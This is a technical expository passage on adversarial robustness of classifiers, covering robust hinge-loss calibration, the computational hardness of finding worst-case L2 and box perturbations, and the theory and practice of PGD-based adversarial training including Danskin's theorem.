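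Awasthi, Frank and colleagues prove that robust convex losses are also not calibrated for one-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If a network's score changes sign within the ball around an input with balanced labels, shrinking its output weights toward zero moves its scores toward zero and its robust hinge risk toward the minimum, but the adversary can still flip its prediction.

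When w is restricted to ||w|| = 1 and inputs have length at most 1, no signed score y w·x exceeds 1, so the robust hinge loss is always 1 + ε − y w·x. The minimiser is then the direction of the mean of yx, which does not depend on the perturbation budget ε.

The simulations by Awasthi, Frank and colleagues illustrate this. In the first, inputs are uniform on the unit circle, a quarter of the labels in one quadrant are wrong, and ε is about 0.71. The unit vector with the lowest robust error, 50.0%, points at 45°, while the hinge minimiser points at 8° and has a robust error of 52.6%. The ramp and sigmoid losses they tested gave almost the same direction as the hinge loss, although both are calibrated for this class under the definition used by Bao and colleagues.

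In the second simulation, the two classes lie on vertical line segments at horizontal positions 0.109 and −0.109, and ε is 0.1. The horizontal unit vector has a robust error of zero. The hinge minimiser points at 78°, because the segments extend much further vertically than horizontally, and its robust error is about 8%. An SVM without a limit on ||w|| would avoid this problem, because the horizontal vector leaves a margin of 0.009 after the attack, and scaling it to length 112 brings the robust hinge loss to zero. A strong penalty on ||w|| would bring the problem back.

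Removing the limit on ||w|| doesn't make the hinge loss consistent for linear classifiers. In the earlier one-feature example, where yᵢxᵢ takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −5, the loss is lowest at w = 0, although any positive w classifies three of the four examples correctly under every attack. No input in this example has balanced labels, so the cause differs from that in the one-input example.

### Consequences in practice

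For photographs, the lack of calibrated losses is probably not the main reason that adversarially trained networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean inputs, although Awasthi, Frank and colleagues suggest that it may explain this gap. If the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured holds for the whole distribution, a sufficiently flexible classifier can bring both the robust hinge risk and the robust error to zero. Networks with a robust error of around 50% are far from that minimum, so limits of training, network size or generalisation are more likely causes.

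Inconsistency is a more serious concern for an SVM on noisy, overlapping data, where the lowest robust hinge risk is well above zero. The upper bound on the robust error still holds, but it is almost uninformative when the average loss is close to 1, as it is for every classifier with small enough weights and offset.

This problem is easy to check for after training a linear classifier, because the robust error of a given hyperplane is simple to compute, even though the best hyperplane is hard to find. When comparing values of C and ε by robust error on held-out examples, one can include the two constant classifiers. In the one-input example, this comparison would favour a constant prediction, with a robust error of about 1/2, over the nearly optimal linear scores, which have a robust error of 1.

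## Finding the worst perturbation for a nonlinear classifier

For a linear classifier, one formula gives both the worst perturbation and the loss it causes. Nonlinear classifiers rarely have such a formula, and training them raises two separate questions. One is whether the robust hinge loss is convex in the classifier's parameters. The other is whether we can compute it, which requires finding the worst perturbation. The table gives the answers for exact computation when perturbations lie in an L2 ball or in a box that limits each feature separately.

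| Score | Robust loss convex in the parameters? | Worst perturbation in an L2 ball | Worst perturbation in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | closed form | closed form |
| Quadratic polynomial | yes | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Cubic polynomial | yes | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | no | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Convexity in the parameters

Suppose the score is linear in its parameters, f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of functions of the input. In a polynomial classifier, φ(x) contains products such as x₁x₂ and x₂³, and θ contains their coefficients. In a kernel classifier, φ(x) contains the similarity K(x, xᵢ) of x to each training input xᵢ, and θ contains one weight for each similarity.

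For a fixed δ, the loss L_δ(θ) = [1 − y θ·φ(x + δ)]₊ is convex in θ, just as the ordinary hinge loss is convex in w. The robust loss R(θ) is the supremum of L_δ(θ) over all permitted δ. For any parameters θ and θ′ and any t between 0 and 1,

L_δ(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ t L_δ(θ) + (1 − t) L_δ(θ′) ≤ t R(θ) + (1 − t) R(θ′).

The right side does not depend on δ, so the bound also holds for the supremum of the left side over δ, which is R(tθ + (1 − t)θ′). The robust loss is therefore convex. The proof does not require φ to be simple or the supremum to be computable.

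Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call the adversarial training of kernel machines a challenging non-convex problem and note that these models are linear in their parameters but not in their input. With two classes, a fixed kernel and the hinge loss, the non-convexity lies entirely in the search for the worst perturbation δ. The loss is generally not concave in δ when the score is nonlinear. If it were, every local maximum would be global and the search would be easy.

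Training depends on this search. If δ is the worst perturbation and the worst score is below 1, then s = −y φ(x + δ) is a subgradient of R at θ. If the search instead returns a δ whose loss is positive but falls short of the maximum by some amount g, the same formula guarantees only

R(θ′) ≥ R(θ) − g + s·(θ′ − θ).

The error g in this inequality can be large enough to make s useless as a guide, even though R is convex.

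With a neural network, the robust loss is usually non-convex in the parameters too. An example is the one-neuron network f(x) = v max(0, ux) with input x = 1, label −1 and ε = 0.5. At (u, v) = (2, 0) and at (0, 2), the score is zero everywhere and the robust loss is 1. At the midpoint (1, 1), the worst input is 1.5 and the robust loss is 2.5, whereas a convex function could not exceed 1 there. The worst input is trivial to find in this example, so the non-convexity in the parameters is a separate difficulty from finding it.

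### A quadratic classifier at two inputs

The score f(x) = 1 − x₁² − 4x₂² is positive inside an ellipse around the origin. If the input is the origin, with label +1 and ε = 0.5, the clean score is 1 and the clean loss is 0. A perturbation δ raises the loss to δ₁² + 4δ₂², which is largest at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The score there is 0 and the loss is 1.

The gradient of the loss, (2δ₁, 8δ₂), is zero at the origin, so a gradient attack that starts at the clean input does not move. An attack that starts elsewhere on the horizontal axis ends at (0.5, 0) or (−0.5, 0). The gradient there points straight out of the ball, so the attack stops with a loss of only 0.25.

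Moving along the circle in either direction from these two stopping points raises the loss, so they are not local maxima. A slight vertical displacement is enough to escape them. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies δ₁ by 1.2 and δ₂ by 1.8, so the ratio δ₂/δ₁ grows by a factor of 1.5. Shrinking δ back to length 0.5 leaves the ratio unchanged. If the ratio starts at 0.001, the perturbation is more vertical than horizontal after 18 steps.

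At the input (0, 0.1), whose clean score is 0.96, a gradient attack can fail more seriously. The perturbation (0, 0.5) lowers the score to −0.44 and flips the prediction. The perturbation (0, −0.5) lowers it only to 0.36, but is also a local maximum of the loss. From about 41% of the starting points on the circle, small uphill steps lead to this weaker perturbation, so the attack misses the classifier's vulnerability.

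### The trust-region problem

For any quadratic classifier, the signed score after a perturbation has the form

q(δ) = δ·Aδ + b·δ + c,

where A is a symmetric matrix, b is a vector and c is the clean signed score. Minimising q over ||δ|| ≤ ε is the trust-region problem. The name comes from optimisation methods that replace a complicated function by a quadratic and trust the replacement only within a ball. If A has a negative eigenvalue, q is not convex, but there is still an exact test for a global minimum. A perturbation δ in the ball is a global minimiser if and only if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

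- (A + λI)δ = −b/2
- A + λI has no negative eigenvalue
- λ = 0 or ||δ|| = ε

To see that the conditions are sufficient, add λ||δ′||² to q(δ′). By the second condition the sum is convex in δ′, and by the first δ minimises it. Every δ′ in the ball therefore satisfies

q(δ′) ≥ q(δ) + λ(||δ||² − ||δ′||²) ≥ q(δ),

where the last step uses the third condition.

At the input (0, 0.1), A is diagonal with entries −1 and −4, and b = (0, −0.8). The perturbation (0, 0.5) satisfies the first condition with λ = 4.8. The eigenvalues of A + 4.8I are 3.8 and 0.8, both positive, so this is the worst perturbation. The weaker perturbation (0, −0.5) satisfies the first condition with λ = 3.2, but A + 3.2I has a negative eigenvalue, −0.8.

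To find λ in general, we compute the eigenvalues aⱼ of A and the component bⱼ of b along each eigenvector. The first condition gives δⱼ = −bⱼ/(2(aⱼ + λ)), so δ gets shorter as λ rises above −a₁, where a₁ is the smallest eigenvalue. If λ = 0 does not satisfy the conditions, a one-dimensional search finds the λ at which δ has length ε. The search can fail when b has no component along the eigenvectors for a₁, because δ may then be shorter than ε for every λ above −a₁. In that case λ = −a₁, and we add enough of one of those eigenvectors to δ to bring its length to ε. This happens at the origin in the example, where b = 0, λ = 4 and the solutions are (0, ±0.5).

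In *Solving the trust-region subproblem by a generalized eigenvalue problem* (2017), Adachi, Iwata and colleagues replace the search with a single eigenvalue computation. If we write v = (A + λI)⁻²b, the requirement ||δ|| = ε becomes b·v = 4ε², which gives

(A + λI)² v = (b·v) b/(4ε²).

This is an eigenvalue problem in λ, and when the solution lies on the sphere, the correct λ is the largest real eigenvalue. At the input (0, 0.1), the second coordinate gives (λ − 4)² = 0.64, which has roots 4.8 and 3.2.

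*A survey of hidden convex optimization* (2019) gives a convex version of the problem. If a₁ is negative, we replace A by A − a₁I and add the constant a₁ε². The new objective is convex, equals q on the sphere and is at most q inside the ball. It is linear along an eigenvector for a₁, so we can move from any minimiser to the sphere along that eigenvector without raising the objective. Both problems therefore have the same minimum.

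For some neural networks, finding the worst perturbation is also a trust-region problem. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) studies the robust hinge loss over an L2 ball for networks with one hidden layer whose units apply a fixed quadratic function. Such a network computes a quadratic polynomial of its input, however many units it has, so its worst perturbation is easy to find. The loss is not convex in the network's weights, but a semidefinite reformulation gives a convex problem.

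### Cubic and higher polynomials

Finding the worst perturbation in an L2 ball becomes NP-hard at degree three. Yurii Nesterov proved this in an unpublished manuscript, and Lim (2013) corrected some minor errors and gave a full proof in *Self-concordance is NP-hard*. The proof uses cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete.

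Give each vertex i a feature uᵢ and each edge ij a feature zᵢⱼ, and let

g(u, z) = Σ uᵢ uⱼ zᵢⱼ, summed over the edges.

Let M be the maximum of g over all inputs (u, z) of length 1, and let ω be the size of the largest clique. Then

M² = (2/27)(1 − 1/ω).

The proof starts from a theorem of Motzkin and Straus. If each vertex has a weight pᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1, the largest value of 2 Σ pᵢpⱼ over the edges is 1 − 1/ω. Substituting pᵢ = uᵢ² turns the weights into a vector u of length 1 and Σ pᵢpⱼ into Σ uᵢ²uⱼ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square root of this sum is the largest value of Σ uᵢuⱼzᵢⱼ over vectors z of length 1. Finally, u and z have to share a total squared length of 1, and the best split gives two thirds to u and one third to z, which multiplies M² by 4/27.

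Consider the classifier f = τ − g at the origin, with label +1 and ε = 1. An adversary can make the score negative exactly when M > τ. M is about 0.192 for a graph that has edges but no triangle, and 2/9 (about 0.222) for a triangle. With τ = 0.21, the classifier is therefore vulnerable exactly when the graph contains a triangle. Triangles are easy to find, but for any k, a suitable τ makes the classifier vulnerable exactly when the graph contains a clique of size k. A polynomial-time test for whether a cubic classifier has an adversarial input would therefore solve the clique problem in polynomial time.

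Scaling the input by r multiplies g by r³, so whenever the maximum is positive, the worst perturbation has the largest allowed norm. Maximising g over the ball is therefore as hard as maximising it over the sphere, and replacing τ by τε³ extends the result to any budget ε.

*Grassmannian optimization is NP-hard* (2024) notes that Nesterov's result also implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the maximum to every relative accuracy α in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/α. The values of M² for cliques of size k − 1 and k differ by about one part in k², so such an algorithm could distinguish them in polynomial time. This argument does not rule out coarser approximations.

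The proof is shorter for quartic polynomials. Lasserre (2026), in *Benign cubic and quartic forms on the sphere*, needs only the substitution pᵢ = uᵢ², which gives a quartic whose maximum over the sphere determines ω. Limiting δ with a penalty instead of a strict budget can make the problem easier. *Sufficiently Regularized Nonnegative Quartic Polynomials are Sum-of-Squares* (2026) contrasts Nesterov's problem with the tractable problem of minimising a polynomial plus a large enough multiple of ||δ||⁴. The two problems are not equivalent, so a solution to the penalised version need not be the worst perturbation within a given budget.

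### Why the box gives different answers

The difficulty of maximising a quadratic depends on the shape of the perturbation set. Over the L2 ball of radius 1, the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the three edges of a triangle has a maximum of 3, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix. Over the box where each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1, the maximum is at a corner because the function is convex. At a corner, each edge whose ends have opposite signs contributes 4 and every other edge contributes 0. The maximum is therefore four times the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups. For the triangle, that number is 2, so the maximum is 8. Finding the maximum cut is NP-hard for general graphs.

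Awasthi and colleagues' 2019 work on polynomial optimisation studies robust learning over the box, so none of their bounds below is a result about L2 perturbations. They assume that some classifier in the class has zero robust error at budget ε. An algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns the class if it runs in polynomial time on polynomially many examples and, with high probability, finds a classifier in the class whose robust error at budget ε/γ is below any chosen positive level. When γ = 1, the algorithm achieves this at the full budget ε, so it gives up no robustness to be efficient.

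The algorithms achieve γ = 1 for linear classifiers and γ = O(√log d) for quadratic ones, where d is the number of features. The quadratic algorithm rounds the solution of a semidefinite relaxation. It finds a perturbation at least as harmful as the worst one in the box, but this perturbation may exceed the box by a factor of up to O(√log d). If it doesn't flip the prediction, no perturbation in the box does.

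To train a classifier, one can write the requirement of zero robust error on the training set as a convex programme in the polynomial's coefficients. Checking whether given coefficients satisfy the programme's robustness constraint is NP-hard. The ellipsoid method, which solves convex problems by repeatedly finding a violated constraint, can use the approximate search instead of an exact check, but the guarantee weakens by the factor γ.

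Learning a robust classifier can be easy even when checking a given one is hard. If all the data lie at one point, for example, a constant classifier is perfectly robust. To show that learning is hard too, Awasthi and colleagues construct on the order of d² labelled points that force any correct quadratic to be close to a chosen one. Assuming NP ≠ RP, which means that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, they show that the achievable γ is at least of order √η. Here η is the factor within which it is hard to approximate the maximum of Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over i < j when every xᵢ is 1 or −1. The best known algorithm for that problem achieves a factor of O(log d), and earlier work proves hardness for a smaller power of log d under a slightly stronger assumption. If the hardness extends to log d, the factor √log d is the best possible.

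They also show that the problem with γ = 1 is hard even when a large error is allowed. No polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the case where some quadratic classifier has zero robust error from the case where every quadratic classifier has robust error above a given constant below 1/4.

The learning framework applies to other norms if an algorithm exists for the corresponding inner maximisation. With an L2 ball, the trust-region solution therefore gives γ = 1 for quadratics, up to numerical precision. For cubics, the clique construction proves that checking a given classifier is hard under L2 perturbations, but not that finding a robust cubic classifier is hard.

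### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which neurons are active, the score is linear and the corresponding inputs form a region with flat sides. Finding the lowest signed score where the ball overlaps one region is a convex problem, but there can be too many regions to search. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that enumerates the regions in time growing as k^((ℓ−1)d), for d features and ℓ − 1 hidden layers with at most k neurons each. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this factor is 10⁴ for two features and 10²⁰ for ten.

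Much of the work on hardness describes the permitted inputs by linear inequalities, which can describe the box but not the L2 ball. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) extends one such NP-hardness theorem to networks in which every hidden layer uses ReLU, by replacing each linear neuron with two ReLU neurons, since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Similarly, |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so a network with two neurons per edge can compute the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that the maximum of this sum over the box 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 is the size of the graph's maximum cut.

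For an L2 ball, a different network also encodes the maximum cut. Use one feature per edge, and give each vertex i a vector aᵢ with an entry of 1 or −1 for every edge that meets it and 0 for the others. Choose the signs so that each edge has a 1 at one end and a −1 at the other. With two ReLU neurons per vertex, a network can compute h(x) = Σᵢ |aᵢ·x|. Then

max over ||x|| ≤ 1 of h(x) = max over signs sᵢ = ±1 of ||Σᵢ sᵢaᵢ||,

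because |aᵢ·x| is the larger of aᵢ·x and −aᵢ·x, and for fixed signs the best x points along the sum. The sum has an entry of 2 or −2 for each edge whose ends have different signs and 0 for every other edge. Its length is twice the square root of the number of edges cut.

For a triangle, the maximum of h is 2√2, or about 2.83. With label +1 and ε = 1, the classifier τ − h(x) is vulnerable at the origin exactly when τ is below the maximum of h. Finding an adversarial input for a ReLU network, or proving that none exists, is therefore NP-hard under L2 perturbations even with one hidden layer.

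Froese and colleagues show that having few features helps only to a limited extent. They study the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive for some input. For a network without offsets, multiplying the input by r ≥ 0 multiplies the output by r. If some input has a negative score, scaling it down therefore gives an input with a negative score in every ball around the origin, whatever the norm or radius. The score at the origin is zero, which counts as a prediction of +1. If the origin has label +1, an adversary can therefore succeed there exactly when −f is positive for some input.

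For a network f with one hidden layer, deciding whether −f is positive anywhere in the ball is W[1]-hard in the number of features d. This is strong evidence against any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the network's size with an exponent that does not depend on d. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so enumeration is essentially optimal. Approximating the maximum of −f over the ball within a constant factor is also hard, because it would reveal whether the maximum is zero or positive. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single feature.

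Bounding the score instead of finding the worst input leads to similar difficulties. If L is the network's L2 Lipschitz constant, the most its score can change per unit of distance, the worst signed score is at least y f(x) − Lε. In 2018, Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extend this to other norms. With two hidden layers, even approximating L within any constant factor is NP-hard. An easily computed upper bound on L still gives a valid guarantee, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

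### Typical instances

NP-hardness concerns the hardest classifiers and inputs, so it doesn't imply that trained classifiers are hard to check. In the two L2 constructions for ReLU networks, the input is at the origin, where every hidden neuron is at its threshold, so even a tiny perturbation can switch any of them on or off.

Most inputs are farther from the thresholds. By the same argument as for a linear classifier, a neuron in the first hidden layer with weight vector u and input value s can switch only if |s| ≤ ε||u||. If m neurons in a network with one hidden layer can switch, the ball meets at most 2ᵐ regions. When m = 12, this means solving at most 4,096 convex problems, even if the network has thousands of neurons. When m = 0, the score is linear throughout the ball and the closed form for linear classifiers is exact. Exact answers are therefore more practical when ε is small.

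Soltanalian shows that, for the box, a network's hardness need not depend on exact coincidences among its weights that random noise would destroy. He encodes a logical formula with m clauses in a network with coefficients between −1 and 1, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and offset. The network's maximum output is at least m/60 from the safety threshold, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no exact method runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of all starting networks. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and the theorem does not cover L2 balls.

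Lasserre studies when local search is enough to minimise a polynomial. Local search can fail on the score 0.75 + x₁³ + 0.5x₂³. At the origin with ε = 1, this score has a global minimum of −0.25 at (−1, 0) and a second local minimum of 0.25 at (0, −1). An attack that reaches the second minimum would stop there without flipping the prediction. Lasserre calls a homogeneous polynomial, one whose terms all have the same degree, benign if every local minimum on the sphere is global. Homogeneous quadratics are always benign, which is why the earlier example had inferior local minima only after the input moved away from the origin. He identifies families of cubics that stay benign after any small enough change to their coefficients, so benign cubics are not isolated. He does not estimate how common they are.

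Experiments with local attacks give only partial evidence about typical difficulty, because a failed attack may have missed an adversarial input. Yadav and colleagues found that the accuracy of kernel machines fell more slowly under attack than that of normally trained neural networks, with differences of up to 40 percentage points on multiclass tasks. They also ran attacks that don't use gradients, to check whether uninformative gradients were hiding vulnerabilities.

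Awasthi and colleagues measured how much a gradient attack can miss. They adversarially trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. They then took 800 random test images on which a projected gradient attack had failed and tried an attack based on semidefinite programming. This second attack found adversarial inputs for 244 of them. Each semidefinite programme took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer.

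## Training by gradient steps on worst-case inputs

Finding the exact worst perturbation for a nonlinear classifier is usually too slow, so adversarial training uses a local search. The training algorithm follows the gradient of the loss to a damaging perturbation, then takes one gradient step on the classifier's parameters at the perturbed input.

### The training loop

For an example (x, y) and parameters θ, one round has three steps:

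1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point in the ball.
2. Repeat k times: compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ, and replace δ by P(δ + α g/||g||).
3. Hold δ fixed and replace θ by θ − η ∇_θ [1 − y f(x + δ)]₊.

The numbers α and η are the step sizes of the attack and of the training. The projection P returns the nearest point in the ball. For the L2 ball,

P(u) = u if ||u|| ≤ ε, and P(u) = εu/||u|| otherwise.

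With ε = 0.5, for example, P moves (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, to (0.3, 0.4). The second step is gradient ascent on the loss, but it is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) because it descends the negative of the loss. Some versions add αg instead of αg/||g||, so their steps shrink when the gradient is small. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) calls the L2 attack the multi-step fast gradient method. For a linear classifier, g always points the same way, so an attack from δ = 0 reaches the closed-form worst perturbation once kα is at least ε.

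Images add a second limit, because each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) project onto the pixel limits first and then onto the ball. The result satisfies both limits, since the second projection moves the input straight towards the original image, but it may not be the nearest such point.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, which takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step. Adversarial training with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps on CIFAR10 and 40 on handwritten digits, which multiplies the computation by about 8 and 41.

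Training on attacks with fewer steps can fail completely to protect a network against stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR10 network on one-step attacks, it classified 95.1% of one-step adversarial inputs correctly but none of those from a seven-step attack. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) varied the number of attack steps used in training on CIFAR10, with a limit of 0.031 per pixel, and tested every network with the same 50-step attack.

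| Attack steps in training | Approximate cost (ordinary training = 1) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 90.5% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 87.7% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 17 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 33 | 77.9% | 48.9% |

Going from 16 to 32 steps nearly doubled the cost without improving accuracy under attack.

### Danskin's theorem

The third step treats δ as a constant, which the closed form justifies for a linear classifier. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives more general conditions under which this is legitimate. Write L(θ, δ) for the loss at x + δ, R(θ) for its maximum over the permitted perturbations, and M(θ) for the set of perturbations that attain this maximum. The theorem assumes that:

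- the permitted set is non-empty and compact, which for a set of vectors means closed and bounded
- L is continuous, and differentiable in θ for every permitted δ
- the gradient ∇_θ L(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ together

Then, as θ moves in a direction h, R changes at the rate

R′(θ; h) = max over δ in M(θ) of h·∇_θ L(θ, δ).

If M(θ) contains only one perturbation δ*, R is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇_θ L(θ, δ*).

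The rate is at least this large because R is never below the loss at any fixed perturbation, and the two are equal at θ for every δ in M(θ). It is no larger because, as the step in θ shrinks, the new worst perturbations approach members of M(θ). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of this result for losses convex in θ, in which the gradient at any member of M(θ) is a subgradient of R.

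The L2 ball is compact, as the theorem requires. The hinge loss has a corner at signed score 1, but we can apply the theorem to 1 − y f(x + δ), whose maximum equals R wherever R is positive. ReLU networks violate the theorem's differentiability assumption. Mądry and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because the points where the loss has no derivative have measure zero and training will never encounter them. This argument is sound for randomly chosen inputs but weaker for worst-case inputs, because if a piecewise linear score has an isolated minimum or maximum inside the ball, it is at a point where linear pieces meet.

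### When worst inputs tie

Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary to justify training on any worst input. It states that if δ* is in M(θ) and the gradient h = ∇_θ L(θ, δ*) is not zero, then −h is a descent direction for R, so a small enough step along it lowers the robust loss. Their proof applies the formula to h and obtains

R′(θ; h) ≥ h·h > 0.

This proves that moving along h raises the robust loss, but not that moving along −h lowers it. For −h, the formula gives

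R′(θ; −h) = −(min over δ in M(θ) of h·∇_θ L(θ, δ)),

which is negative only if h has a positive dot product with the gradient at every worst perturbation. The corollary is correct when there is only one worst perturbation, but it can fail when several tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found the error.

Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a short counterexample. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so δ = 1 is a worst case, and the gradient there is 1. A step of size η then moves θ to −η and raises the robust loss, |θ|, from 0 to η. However, θ = 0 already minimises the robust loss, so no direction would have lowered it.

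The same failure can occur where a descent direction exists. An example is the classifier f(x) = 2w₁x + w₂x², with input x = 0, label +1, and perturbations |δ| ≤ 1. At w = (0, −1), the perturbed input has score −δ², so δ = 1 and δ = −1 are equally bad, each with loss 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −(2δ, δ²), which is (−2, −1) at δ = 1 and (2, −1) at δ = −1.

A gradient step of size η at δ = 1 moves w to (2η, −1 + η). The loss at δ = 1 falls to 2 − 5η (or to zero if η > 0.4), but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 2 + 3η. The robust loss therefore rises for every positive η. Averaging the two gradients gives (0, −1). A step of size η in the opposite direction moves w to (0, −1 + η), and for η up to 1 the robust loss falls to 2 − η.

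Averaging works here because the gradients have equal lengths. If they were (10, 0) and (−1, 1), a step against their average would raise the second loss. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If that average is zero, no descent direction exists.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble at practical step sizes. At w = (0.001, −1), the only worst perturbation is δ = −1 and the robust loss is 2.002. A small enough gradient step from there lowers the loss, but a step of size 0.01 overshoots and raises it to 2.028. Near-ties seem to be common in neural networks. Cevher shows that attacks on the same input from different starting points end at distinct perturbations with similar losses, and Mądry and colleagues found the same.

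Latorre and colleagues propose an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several worst inputs at each step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as using a finite number of worst inputs to approximate the steepest descent direction over all of them. In a CIFAR10 experiment by Latorre and colleagues, training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early in training. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training. PGD still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they acknowledge that current theory can't explain why. The corollary is wrong, but these results don't show that its error limits the networks most people train.

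### Why subgradient steps can still converge

In the example, the rise in loss does not prevent convergence, because the score is linear in w and the robust loss is therefore convex. The gradient s at any worst input with positive loss is a subgradient, so for any minimiser w*,

||w − ηs − w*||² ≤ ||w − w*||² − 2η(R(w) − R(w*)) + η²||s||².

A step brings w closer to w* whenever η is positive and less than 2(R(w) − R(w*))/||s||², even if it raises the loss.

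In the example, the robust loss is at least 1 because the score at δ = 0 is zero for every w, and it equals 1 at w = (0, 0). With η = 0.1, the step using δ = 1 moves w from (0, −1) to (0.2, −0.9). This raises the loss from 2 to 2.3 but reduces the squared distance to (0, 0) from 1 to 0.85. Now δ = −1 is the only worst perturbation, and the next step moves w to (0, −0.8), where the loss is 1.8. Two steps with averaged gradients would have reached the same point.

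Adding up the inequality over T steps shows that the lowest robust loss reached exceeds the minimum by at most

D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where D is the initial distance to a minimiser and G is an upper bound on the length of the subgradients. Choosing η = D/(G√T) reduces this to DG/√T. In the example D = 1 and G = √5, so 500 steps are enough to guarantee a loss within 0.1 of the minimum.

Suppose the robust loss is convex in the parameters and each attack falls short of the worst loss by at most q. The subgradient inequality then weakens by q, as in the previous section, and so does the final bound. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because their robust loss is usually not convex.

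### Attacks that fall short

Mądry and colleagues offer a different justification for networks. If the attack stops at a local maximum, that perturbation is the worst one in some smaller region, and Danskin's theorem applies to an adversary confined to that region. Training then lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack found. However, the loss at another perturbation may rise, even if there is no tie for the worst perturbation in the smaller region.

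The evidence that this training works in practice comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran attacks from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The local maxima were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that one run usually finds about as high a loss as many runs would, although it can't rule out isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely reach. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, but reports that training with them still gives good empirical robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

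How well an attack works also depends on the number of steps it takes. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set of tests, for more steps than usual on 88 CIFAR10 images and 85 larger photographs. The number of steps needed to reach the best result varied widely between images, and the default limit often stopped the attack too early. They warn that in training, which normally uses few steps, a poor perturbation can give a misleading parameter update.

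The hinge loss can also leave an attack with no gradient to follow. The gradient with respect to δ is −y∇f(x + δ) where the signed score is below 1, and zero where it is above 1. In the earlier linear example with w = (3, 4) and x = (0.6, 0.2), the clean signed score is 2.6, so a hinge attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there and finds a loss of zero. At ε = 0.6, however, the worst perturbation flips the prediction and causes a loss of 1.4. Because the attack misses this perturbation, the example contributes nothing to the gradient used in the training step.

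Random starting points help only if they land where the score is below 1. In this example, that region covers about 18% of the disc. With hundreds of features and the same scores and weight length, almost no random start would succeed, because nearly all points in a high-dimensional ball are close to perpendicular to w.

The remedy is to choose the perturbation by minimising the signed score yf(x + δ) instead of maximising the loss directly. This search uses g = −y∇f(x + δ) everywhere, and only the training step applies the hinge. As with a linear classifier, a perturbation that minimises the signed score also maximises the loss.

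### Should the adversary maximise the training loss?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* to having the adversary maximise a surrogate loss. The surrogate is suitable for the learner to minimise because it is an upper bound on the error. But a large upper bound does not guarantee an error, so a perturbation can maximise the surrogate without changing the prediction.

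Their example uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation leads to probabilities of 0.11 for the first class, 0.09 for the second and 0.1 for each of the others, so the prediction stays correct. Another leads to 0.49 for the first class and 0.51 for the second, so the prediction is wrong. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first perturbation and 0.71 for the second. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

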